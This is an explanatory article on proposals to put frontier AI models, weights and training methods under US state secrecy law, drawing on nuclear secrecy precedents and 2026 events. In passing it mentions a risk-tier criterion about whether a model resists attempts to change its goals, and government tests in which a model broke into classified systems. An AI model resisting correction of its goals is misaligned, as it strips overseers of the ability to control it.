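# Proposals to place frontier AI models and research under state secrecy law

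## What state secrecy is and which parts of AI it could cover

State secrecy law lets a government withhold information that it thinks would harm national security if it spread, and punish people who pass it on. In the United States, it mostly covers things that the government itself knows or has paid for, such as war plans, the names of agents or the design of a submarine. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because since 1946 a statute has made information about them secret no matter who produces it. Some writers and officials now want similar treatment for frontier models, meaning the AI models at or near the highest general capability at a given time, or for the research behind them. Private companies build nearly all of these models, mostly with private money, and sell access to the public. The proposals would therefore extend a system designed for the government's own secrets to technology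 that the government did not make and does not own.

### How classification works

Classification begins when an official judges how much harm would follow if a piece of information got out and assigns it one of three levels. Confidential means the official expects damage to national security, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. These levels come from a presidential order, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, not an act of Congress. Only the president, the vice president, the heads of certain agencies and officials to whom they have delegated the power can make this first decision, which lawyers call original classification.

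Most classification is derivative. An analyst who writes a memo that draws on a Secret report marks the memo Secret too, and needs no special authority to do so. She bases the marking on either the source document or a classification guide, which lists the classified facts about one programme and their levels.

To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a need to know, which means that their task requires that particular information. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't give access to every Top Secret file. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter on the nuclear secrecy system, civilian science administrators imposed strict need-to-know compartments on wartime research in 1940, largely to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. The secretary of their committee later conceded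 that they had probably taken this too far, and that more exchange between programmes would have saved time and manpower.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, then extended these controls to many employees of private corporations, colleges and universities for the first time in American history. Classification inside a private company therefore has a precedent, but those employees were working on a government project, unlike most AI researchers.

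### Four legal tools that people confuse

Discussions of "locking down" AI tend to confuse classification with three other kinds of rule. The four differ in whom they bind and who can release the information.

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Mainly cleared people and the organisations that handle classified material | Giving the information to anyone who lacks a clearance or a need to know | The government |
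| Statutory secrecy over private information | Anyone who holds information of the kind that the statute describes, or who receives an order under it | Disclosing the information, even if it is the holder's own work | The government |
| Export control | Anyone who holds a listed item or technology | Sending it abroad, or releasing it to a foreign national at home, without a licence | The government, usually by granting a licence |
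| Trade secret protection | Employees, contractors and others who owe the owner confidence, and anyone who steals the secret | Taking, using or disclosing the secret without the owner's consent | The owner |

Suppose a researcher at a private AI company, working without government funding, finds a way to train an equally good model at half the cost. Trade secret law already protects the method. If she takes it to a competitor, her employer can sue, and in serious cases prosecutors can charge her with theft. But the protection belongs to the company, which is free to publish the method. The law also doesn't stop a rival from using the same method if it discovers it independently.

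Under export control, the same researcher could explain her method to an American colleague. If the technology were on the government's control list, she might need a licence to explain it to a colleague from China, because the law treats that conversation as an export (a "deemed export") even if it takes place in the United States. American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, so they are poorly suited to keeping a scientific idea out of journals.

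Statutory secrecy would go much further. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers information on nuclear weapons and on the production and use of their special materials. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide. If Congress passed a similar law for AI and it covered the researcher's method, she could not lawfully describe the method to an uncleared friend, even though she had worked it out alone at home. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* calls the 1946 act and its 1954 successor the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The Invention Secrecy Act is similar but works case by case, through secrecy orders that forbid particular patent applicants to disclose their inventions.

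Ordinary classification might not apply to a private researcher's method. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the method does not appear to meet any of these conditions. Whether an official could bring it under the order is disputed, and much of the legal argument over AI secrecy depends on the answer.

### What there is to keep secret

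"Classify the model" is an ambiguous instruction, because a frontier model has several parts and different people hold them.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They are stored as a set of files, often hundreds of gigabytes or more, and anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model. For most leading American models, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or in a cloud provider's data centres, and customers send questions and get answers without receiving the files. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

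The training recipe is the set of methods, code, data choices and settings the developer used to make the model. Some of it is stored in code repositories, and parts have been published in papers. Employees also know a good deal of it, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Evaluation results are findings from tests of what a model can do, including whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. Developers publish some results and keep others private, and the government also holds some. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes earlier agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, could get access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the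 testing.

Copying a model's weights and learning the recipe for making it are different kinds of loss, as the release of R1 shows fairly well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length before it answers, and anyone with the hardware could run it that same day. DeepSeek also published a paper on its main training method but withheld the training data and code. Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had all of R1's weights but still could not simply make another R1, and within days they started a public project to reconstruct the missing pieces. Meanwhile, a group at Berkeley used the published method, without R1's weights, to train a far smaller model to solve a number puzzle for about $30 worth of computing.

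A thief who copies a model's weights gets a working model immediately, without the cost of training it, but doesn't necessarily learn how to build the next one. A rival who learns the training recipe still has to find the chips and data, but can then go on to build successors. The two also need different protection. Weights are files kept in a limited number of places, so a company can guard and encrypt them. A recipe is harder to contain because one person can carry it out of the building in memory, and somebody else may discover it anyway. A developer can partly get around both kinds of protection through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to pick up some of its capability without seeing the weights.

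Existing classification rules probably cover evaluation results more easily than any other part of AI. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, June 2026) describes government tests of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. Because a list of vulnerabilities in classified networks is information about the government's own systems, officials can classify it under the ordinary rules while the model that found them remains a commercial product.

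### Secrecy, ownership and security

State secrecy can exist without nationalization, though people tend to treat the two, along with security, as one package because of nuclear history. The 1946 act both created Restricted Data and moved control of all aspects of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian government commission. In 1954, Congress let private companies own and run nuclear reactors but kept Restricted Data in force.

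Nationalization means that the state takes ownership or control of a company or its assets. It needn't involve secrecy. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, is a federal corporation that sells electricity openly. The state can also impose secrecy without nationalizing anything. An inventor under a secrecy order still owns the invention, and a defence firm listed on the stock exchange may hold classified designs for decades.

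Security requirements also differ from state secrecy. A government could require AI companies to encrypt their weights, vet their staff and report break-ins while leaving them free to publish all their research results. The White House has moved some way in this direction, though only through an agreement with companies that doesn't make any fact about a model secret. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and six companies settled on the commitments on 3 December 2026. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of that month, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Among other things, the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

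### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports that the United States government has classified a private frontier model itself. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that this hasn't happened than it would be for most government acts, because officials need not announce what they classify. However, several lesser restrictions are in place, and some involve secrecy.

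President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it tells agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Service describes the scheme as voluntary and short of formal licensing. The test is classified, but developers can still sell a model that meets it.

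The administration has also not published the framework for these reviews. Semafor, in *View*, argued that this was less sinister than it looked because the science of testing models is too immature for there to be much to hide yet. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was more critical. He called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and in October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), which would mean the reviews do not cover the only kind of release that cannot be reversed.

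Other measures restrict who may use a model or buy the hardware for it. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its newest models, and the company responded by switching both off for everyone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule of 16 November aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted computing power through overseas data centres. Such a rule slows rivals who already know how to build a model, but it does not keep the methods secret.

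The armed forces use commercial models in secret, but this does not make the models themselves classified. The Decoder, in *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, relayed a Reuters report that officials wanted commercial AI tools at every classification level, and noted that Anthropic's Claude was already available on classified networks through other providers. The same product was on sale to the public. The Pentagon has also discussed letting companies train separate military versions on classified data, which would come closer to creating a classified model, as The Decoder reported in *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would combine a copy of a model with the data inside an accredited data centre, and company staff would need clearances to enter. Since a model can reproduce parts of what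 it learned, the government would presumably treat the resulting weights as classified too. The original model would remain unclassified and in commercial use.

The nearest thing so far to secrecy over the research itself concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and stored files. On 2 December 2026 the NSA revealed that AI companies had privately told the government of previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. The Hindustan Times report *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said that the details and the companies' names were not public, and that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. A day later, according to a summary in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), the New York Times cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the NSA had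 asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small, separate team in close contact with the agency.

This resembles a compartment with a need-to-know rule, but the reports describe a request and mention no legal order. OpenAI had apparently begun to restrict the work before the request became public. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in about mid-November to keep the company's models away from any mathematics that might defeat encryption. Anthropic, however, published four theoretical papers on 30 November about attacking the newer encryption standards that are meant to withstand quantum computers. Neither the NSA nor the two companies have confirmed or denied the request, and it isn't publicly known whether the companies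 agreed to it.

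## Who has called for secrecy, and the argument they share

Most of the prominent calls for secrecy over frontier AI date from 2024 and 2025. The people making them include a former AI company researcher, a political scientist and two people who work on AI safety, and they want different things kept secret. Few of them describe an actual law. Nearly all compare AI with the atomic bomb and worry that China will steal what American companies build.

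### The published calls

In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen considered what would follow if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, were like the atomic bomb. He wrote that American AI labs were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and so "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized". Fortune (2024) reported this as a worry about Chinese spies. He may have meant the conclusion to make the comparison look absurd, since by December he was describing government control of AI as a horror. People who accept the comparison have continued to quote the Swiss cheese line.

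Leopold Aschenbrenner called for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued for protecting both model weights and "algorithmic secrets", roughly the technical breakthroughs in a training recipe. He thought protecting the secrets was more urgent, because stealing the weights of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would not help China much, but companies were already developing the methods they would later use to build AGI.

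Aschenbrenner's case for keeping methods secret rests partly on how fast they improve. He put the gain at about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes roughly a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. Over four years, the gains multiply to about a hundredfold. He also guessed that American export controls on Nvidia chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. On those figures, one year's leaked methods would fully offset the effect of the chip controls on a Chinese lab. The figures are rough, as he acknowledges, but they explain why he worries more about researchers talking at San Francisco parties than about someone stealing files from a server.

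The measures Aschenbrenner wanted would make an AI company something like a weapons laboratory. Data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and guarded on the scale of a military base. Researchers would need security clearances, work in the sealed rooms that the government uses for classified material, and have less freedom to leave their jobs. Aschenbrenner does not propose a statute, but he says that only the government can subject staff to intense vetting and threaten them with prison for leaks, and both powers are features of secrecy law.

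He also may not have been making a proposal. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of the series, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He thought the government wouldn't need to nationalize AI companies, because they could end up working with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The recommendation does not specify any information to classify, although it is often cited as a call for secrecy and the original Manhattan Project was secret.

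The most explicit call came in August 2025 from Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University who has written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, he asked the government to create a new form of classification that would make both the models and the techniques for building them state secrets, at least for the riskiest of three tiers. The White House would convene a task force of AI executives, independent computer scientists and security officials to decide which models belonged in that tier. They would consider whether a model could plan and make decisions on its own, whether it resisted attempts to change its goals, and whether it had both military and civilian uses.

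Arnold was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed a law requiring companies to disclose their safety tests. Arnold said that he valued transparency but that it could not keep spies out. He compared the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories, where nobody would think disclosure rules were enough.

A month later, *Governing AI R&D*, by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025), described how a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act might classify AI research. Congress would let certain agencies classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, and researchers could publish their findings once the government had declassified them. Mark and Scher call this sound policy but say they do not specifically endorse making it a priority. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced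 AI could escape human control and has drafted a treaty that would restrict some research internationally.

Aschenbrenner wants to keep methods from China so that America can build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) first and have time to make it safe. Mark and Scher are at least as worried about anyone building it before the government can be confident that it is safe. A classification law could serve either aim, but the aim would affect whether researchers with access to the classified work were supposed to speed up or stop.

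The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, lists "security classifications" among the tools that officials might try if a company refused certain government uses of its models, alongside export controls and the government's power as a customer. It also quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and treats the phrase as contingency planning. The article expects companies to stay in private hands while more of their staff get clearances and more of their work for the government becomes secret. A good deal of AI development could therefore become classified even if nobody had called for it.

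### What Andreessen says officials told him

If Andreessen's later account is right, some officials were thinking about classifying AI research before most of these proposals appeared. In December 2024 he described his meetings with the Biden administration that May to the journalist Bari Weiss, in an interview The Free Press published as *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said officials had warned him against funding AI start-ups because they meant to confine the technology to a few large companies that would work closely with the government. He objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that people already knew. According to him, the officials replied that during the Cold War the government had classified entire areas of physics, which then disappeared from public view, and that it would do the same to the mathematics underlying AI if it decided it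 needed to.

Andreessen told this story as a reason to oppose the administration and was not proposing secrecy himself. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said they were a large part of why he endorsed Donald Trump. In another account, which Mind Matters reproduces, he says he and his business partner Ben Horowitz met "very senior people in the White House", but he doesn't say which of them talked about physics.

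There are a few reasons to be careful with the story. Andreessen had money in AI start-ups and had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. His firm has also given a milder version, in a conversation quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, where the complaint is that White House officials believed start-ups wouldn't be important and only a few companies would be able to build big models. That is a prediction about the market, which someone who disliked it could easily have heard as a plan. The administration's public measures were also much gentler than the threat Andreessen describes. Its 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results to the government but left them free to publish their methods.

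Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rejected part of the account. According to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*, he called it a "conspiracy theory" and said nobody in the meetings he attended had suggested limiting AI to a few companies. But Altman was never an official and would have been at different meetings, and he isn't reported to have mentioned classification.

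Former officials have said little about it publicly. In a 2025 interview that readers discussed under the title *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, the journalist Ezra Klein put Andreessen's criticism to Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI. Buchanan defended the administration's approach in general, saying it had tried to build institutions that the next team could use. He neither confirmed nor denied the remark about physics, and no other former official seems to have confirmed or denied it either. *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), from the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America, reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed the story in March 2026 during the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The remark may well be genuine, but Sacks added no new witness, so it still rests on Andreessen's word. By his account, it was a conditional threat made in a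 private meeting, not a policy.

### The argument in four premises

The written proposals differ in their details, but they mostly depend on the same four claims:

1. The weights or training recipes of frontier models give great military power to whoever has them, or would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. The private companies that build these models can't protect them from a determined state.
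3. Secrecy law would protect them better than measures that a government could take without it.
4. The extra protection would be worth more than it costs in slower research, lost openness and weaker oversight.

The argument for a secrecy law requires all four premises to be true. Someone who accepts only the first two has reason to want much better security, but not yet a secrecy law.

### Whether the information is that powerful

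Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Even if Chinese companies had been far behind, China could run many copies of the model to design better ones, and the American lead would disappear. He thinks a lead of even a few months in superintelligence could be militarily decisive.

One objection is that a secrecy law would have to start with existing models, which are general-purpose products that millions of people use for ordinary work. Unlike a bomb design, which has essentially one use, a method for training a better language model improves everything the model does, from translating letters to finding flaws in software. Even finding flaws is useful to defenders, who want to fix them. On this view, the case for secrecy rests on a forecast about future systems, which can't justify treating today's methods as weapons secrets.

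Aschenbrenner replies that recipes need protection years before the models they lead to, because nobody can take back a leaked method. He adds that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The government built the bomb first and companies built power stations later, just as Boeing made bombers before it used the same technology for the 707 airliner.

The Boeing example is weaker than it looks, because AI has developed in the opposite order. Boeing started with a military customer and then moved into civilian markets, whereas AI companies already have a large civilian market, and a secrecy law would have to pull part of it back. The argument about timing is stronger, because if a method will be decisive in three years, waiting until everyone agrees on that would take too long. But researchers publish and discuss many methods, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which will matter.

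Recent events have made the premise more plausible for at least one kind of danger. In 2024 Aschenbrenner guessed that a model "autonomously hacking critical systems" might finally alarm the US government, and Anthropic's Mythos has since alarmed it for roughly that reason. Anthropic released Mythos only to selected partners, not to the general public. The Cairo Review argues that any company that does this has already conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

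That seems right about who should be able to use such a model, and by extension about its weights. But Anthropic could limit the harm from Mythos by choosing its customers, without a ban on discussing how to train models. So Mythos is decent evidence for guarding particular weights but fairly weak evidence for classifying a field of research, which is what Mark and Scher describe.

The Cairo Review raises another objection to treating "powerful" and "dangerous" as the same thing. It criticises Anthropic for moving from the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules to the claim that America must stay decisively ahead of China. The more catastrophic Americans say the technology is, the more reason China has to see American AI companies as part of a military programme and to respond with its own. Proponents of secrecy can reply that China would pursue the technology anyway. Aschenbrenner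 thinks so, and adds that a lead of one or two years would give America time to be careful, while a lead of one or two months would not. But the lead only helps if America uses it to work on safety, and secrecy law would not make it do so.

### Whether companies can protect it

Much of the debate about company security uses a five-level scale that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, devised for protecting model weights. Level 1 should stop amateur hackers. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), level 5 should stop the best-resourced state agencies, which have more than a thousand people and can combine hacking with bribery, hardware tampering and physical attack. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most AI companies at level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research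 and development.

Proponents also cite the case of a Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, he pasted code into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google probably has better security than most AI companies. Arnold relies more on *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that concluded foreign powers had probably already penetrated the leading companies.

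This evidence shows that the companies' security is weak, but not how much has leaked. Andreessen said that China steals American code every night, but called this "my own assumption". Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed expert who thought China could probably still steal AGI weights after a private crash programme to improve security, if that were its first priority. Seven months after his essay, DeepSeek published its method for training R1, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had stolen anything. OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had used distillation, which would not have required a break-in.

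The strongest argument against this premise is that governments also lose secrets. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, despite fences, censorship and background checks. Aschenbrenner's own list of what spies can do includes infiltrating an atomic weapons programme with no connection to outside networks and stealing 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Some private firms, by contrast, keep secrets very well. He mentions quantitative trading firms, where an employee could reveal the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, but apparently few do.

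Aschenbrenner accepts most of this. He says trading firms show that AI companies could protect themselves from ordinary commercial espionage if they tried, but trading firms don't face a state willing to spend billions of dollars and to seduce or threaten their employees. He admits that the government's record is imperfect but argues that only the government has the legal powers, the guarded sites and the knowledge of how foreign agencies work. He claims that a government-run effort would leak less than a private one, and that even a modest improvement would be worth having.

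The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that secrecy law is needed, because companies can get the government's help without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's Security Level 5 Taskforce is drafting a technical standard for level 5 and wants federal agencies to work with AI companies on the research. One bill would have the NSA write a security "playbook" for AI companies, and Arnold himself calls it a critical first step. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that most staff would not have to work in sealed facilities, because most of the work does not require direct access to the full weights. The premise that companies can't stop a top intelligence agency therefore holds up fairly well for companies acting alone, but much less well for companies that have public money, advice and inspection.

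Gladstone's report also raises a problem for both sides of the debate. Much of the equipment in American data centres comes from China, and the report warned that even a national project, if it used the existing supply chain, would risk building Chinese back doors into its facilities, which classifying the work would not remove.

### The two premises that nobody has yet shown

Whether secrecy law would add protection depends on how leaks happen and whether the threat of prison prevents them. Advocates of secrecy offer very little evidence on either question. They tend to show at length that the companies are insecure and then assume that the law would fix it.

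Aschenbrenner argues that strict security is worth the delay it would cause. If it slowed American research by 10 per cent, he says, keeping 90 per cent of the progress as a national advantage would clearly be better than keeping none of it because China had stolen everything. He thinks the government has to impose the delay on all companies, because no single company will accept it while its competitors don't. The point about competition is a good one. But he should compare strict security with what would leak under good security without secrecy law, rather than with total theft, and his 10 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement. The proposals don't provide the evidence about leaks, prosecutions and the speed of research needed to judge whether the protection from secrecy would outweigh the harm.

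### Other policies that the nuclear comparison supports

In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, also compared AI with nuclear weapons. The comparison alone is not a call for classification, because secrecy is only one of several ways governments have controlled nuclear technology.

Proponents' favourite historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi did this voluntarily. No secrecy law required it, and Congress didn't pass the Atomic Energy Act until 1946. German scientists made a faulty measurement of their own, had nothing to check it against, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German bomb, while the history cited by Mark and Scher claims only that the German effort might have gone significantly differently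 if Fermi had published.

The later history is ambiguous too. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may be part of the reason that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there has been no widely publicised case of a terrorist group getting a bomb. But they point out that the basic science was already public and that a weapon required enormous infrastructure. If uranium and factories were the real obstacle, the natural lesson for AI is to control chips. Mark and Scher call chips "the fissile material of the future", but they also compare advances in AI methods to nuclear science, so they want to control both.

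Nuclear power regulation is another model. American reactor operators need one licence to build and another to run, and the rules are largely public. Mark and Scher propose similar approval for frontier models alongside secrecy, but a government could adopt it without the secrecy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, takes something like this approach and calls for published hazard levels and examiners based at the companies. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested international coordination modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly including China, according to The Cairo Review. Such an agency would need countries to show their AI work to foreign inspectors, which would be difficult if they had classified it.

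## Two statutes that already make private information secret

The Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act both date from the early Cold War, so there is an incomplete record of how they have worked when applied to people who never agreed to keep a secret.

### How information enters and leaves the nuclear category

Restricted Data now covers "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved into another category. Congress's original definition, in the 1946 act, covered largely the same subjects, and the 1954 act added weapon design by name.

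The definition mentions no author, owner or official, so nuclear information is secret by default until an official declassifies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* traces the government's power over private work to the word "all" in the definition.

This default made more sense in 1946 than it might for a new subject. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic energy information inside the Manhattan Project was "born classified", and that officials gave little thought to principles until they considered releasing some of it near the end of the war. Congress kept the project's practice after the war. Because the project had produced most of the sensitive knowledge, the rule at first took little from anyone outside it.

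The U.S. Code sets out how data leave the category. The Department of Energy, which now holds the Atomic Energy Commission's role in this process, must continuously review the data and release whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into a second category, confusingly called Formerly Restricted Data, which remains classified but which they protect much like other defence secrets. Since 2013 they have been able to move weapon design information back to the first category.

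Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), information stays classified even if someone publishes it without permission, and people with access must not comment on whether it is accurate. Officials can also classify a document that contains only unclassified facts if it combines them in a revealing way.

In other respects the regulations are less strict than the statute. An official in the Department of Energy may classify new information only if its release would create undue risk. The official must consider whether experts already know it, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publication would benefit public debate or economic growth. If the official has significant doubt, the information must be left unclassified. Officials may not classify anything to restrain competition or to save an organisation from embarrassment.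 But until an official decides, new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data.

The regulations also presume that basic science, including mathematics and theoretical physics, is unclassified. In Andreessen's account, officials said the government had classified entire areas of physics. Whether or not that happened earlier in the Cold War, the current rules presume the opposite, even for nuclear work.

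### People who never worked for the government

The Atomic Energy Act binds any "person", including companies and universities. A physicist breaks the law if she passes on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, even if she worked it out herself and has never held a clearance. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources. By their account, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb on similar grounds.

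Public interest groups criticised the idea of classifying private work, and in 1998 the Department of Energy responded with a procedural safeguard (Secrecy News, 2001). Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy may classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing and can't delegate the decision. They must also announce each decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the announcement need not reveal any details.

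This safeguard is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear information is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists. If private information becomes secret only when the secretary signs, it wasn't born secret. But if the signature only confirms that the information was already secret, an author who showed the work to a friend the day before the signing may have broken the law. No court seems to have settled the question, so a careful researcher would have to assume the stricter reading.

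The safeguard is also easier to remove than the statute behind it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which these regulations would expire five years after the rule took effect, unless the department extended them. If they expired, the statutory definition of Restricted Data would remain in force, but the secretary's signature would no longer be required.

### KMS Fusion and SILEX

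Two companies show how the doctrine can affect private research, though neither is a perfect test. Around 1970, KMS Fusion, of Ann Arbor, Michigan, began working on producing energy by imploding tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers so that the hydrogen fused. Its founder, Keeve "Kip" Siegel, funded the work privately. But the physics overlaps with that of a hydrogen bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission treated important parts of the work, including the pellet design, as Restricted Data.

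In the commission's view, the statute already covered the information, so no new classification was needed. After negotiations, the commission let KMS continue at the company's own expense under a contract that brought the work within the commission's security rules. KMS's leading physicist, Keith Brueckner, had also been a consultant to the commission with access to classified research, so the government could also argue that his ideas were not wholly private.

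In May 1974 KMS detected neutrons from fusion in a laser-compressed pellet, apparently before any government laboratory did. Siegel collapsed while testifying to a congressional committee the following March and died soon afterwards. The company then relied largely on government contracts and lost its main one around 1990. Secrecy made it harder to show investors what they were buying, but it would be unfair to blame it for the company's failure to build a power station, since nobody else has built a commercial one with lasers. The Department of Energy declassified most of the field in 1993, about two decades after KMS had needed to talk about it.

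SILEX is a way of enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 an American enrichment company, USEC, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. In June 2001 the secretary of energy classified part of the process because it could enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The notice in the Federal Register (2001), a few sentences long, names the two companies and identifies the classified parts only as "certain elements" of the process.

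According to Secrecy News, an official called the process "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest the decision. The newsletter later described SILEX as the only case of its kind, then published a correction in which the head of the department's classification office recalled at least one other case, involving a different kind of laser enrichment.

SILEX continued as a business after it was classified. USEC stopped funding the work in 2003, but General Electric and Hitachi took it up, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that their joint venture had won a federal licence for an enrichment plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. The venture never built the plant. Silex Systems remained a listed company and later joined the Canadian uranium producer Cameco in planning a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Arms control groups had opposed the Wilmington licence because they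 thought the process could help weapons spread, so they evidently didn't think classification was enough protection.

The SILEX case is the better precedent for classifying private AI methods, because the government acted on work it had neither commissioned nor paid for. It also shows that a company can keep owning, licensing and developing a classified technology. But anyone who wants to enrich uranium in the United States needs the government's permission anyway, and the likely customers are a handful of power companies, so Silex and USEC had good reasons to cooperate. An AI company with millions of customers and many foreign researchers would have much more to lose and would be more likely to sue.

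### When a model produces nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some of what AI models produce. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to design part of an implosion bomb. The model was trained only on public physics papers, but it combines them into a correct design that the government has never released. Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton, argue that this answer may well be Restricted Data and that supplying it may be an unlawful communication, even though the underlying facts were public and nobody at the company had known the answer.

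They then ask whether the company would have had "reason to believe" that the information could injure the United States. They think a company's own warnings might count against it, and they quote Anthropic's October 2024 warning that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real nuclear and other risks. The judge in the *Progressive* case had more or less inferred the magazine's state of mind from the harm the article could do, and a court could treat a developer the same way.

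Zhang and Henderson's claim that there is a "high chance" of liability seems too confident. As they acknowledge, the *Progressive* decision isn't binding on other courts. A magazine also knows what is in an article before printing it, while an AI company usually hasn't seen an answer before a customer gets it. A general warning that models might one day give dangerous answers is fairly weak evidence that the company had reason to expect a particular one. And if warnings created liability, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them.

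The model's weights are a harder case than its answers. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model, or at least the part of its weights that holds the nuclear information, could be "born secret" if the public could extract that information. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and filters the answers, they think only the answers might be secret.

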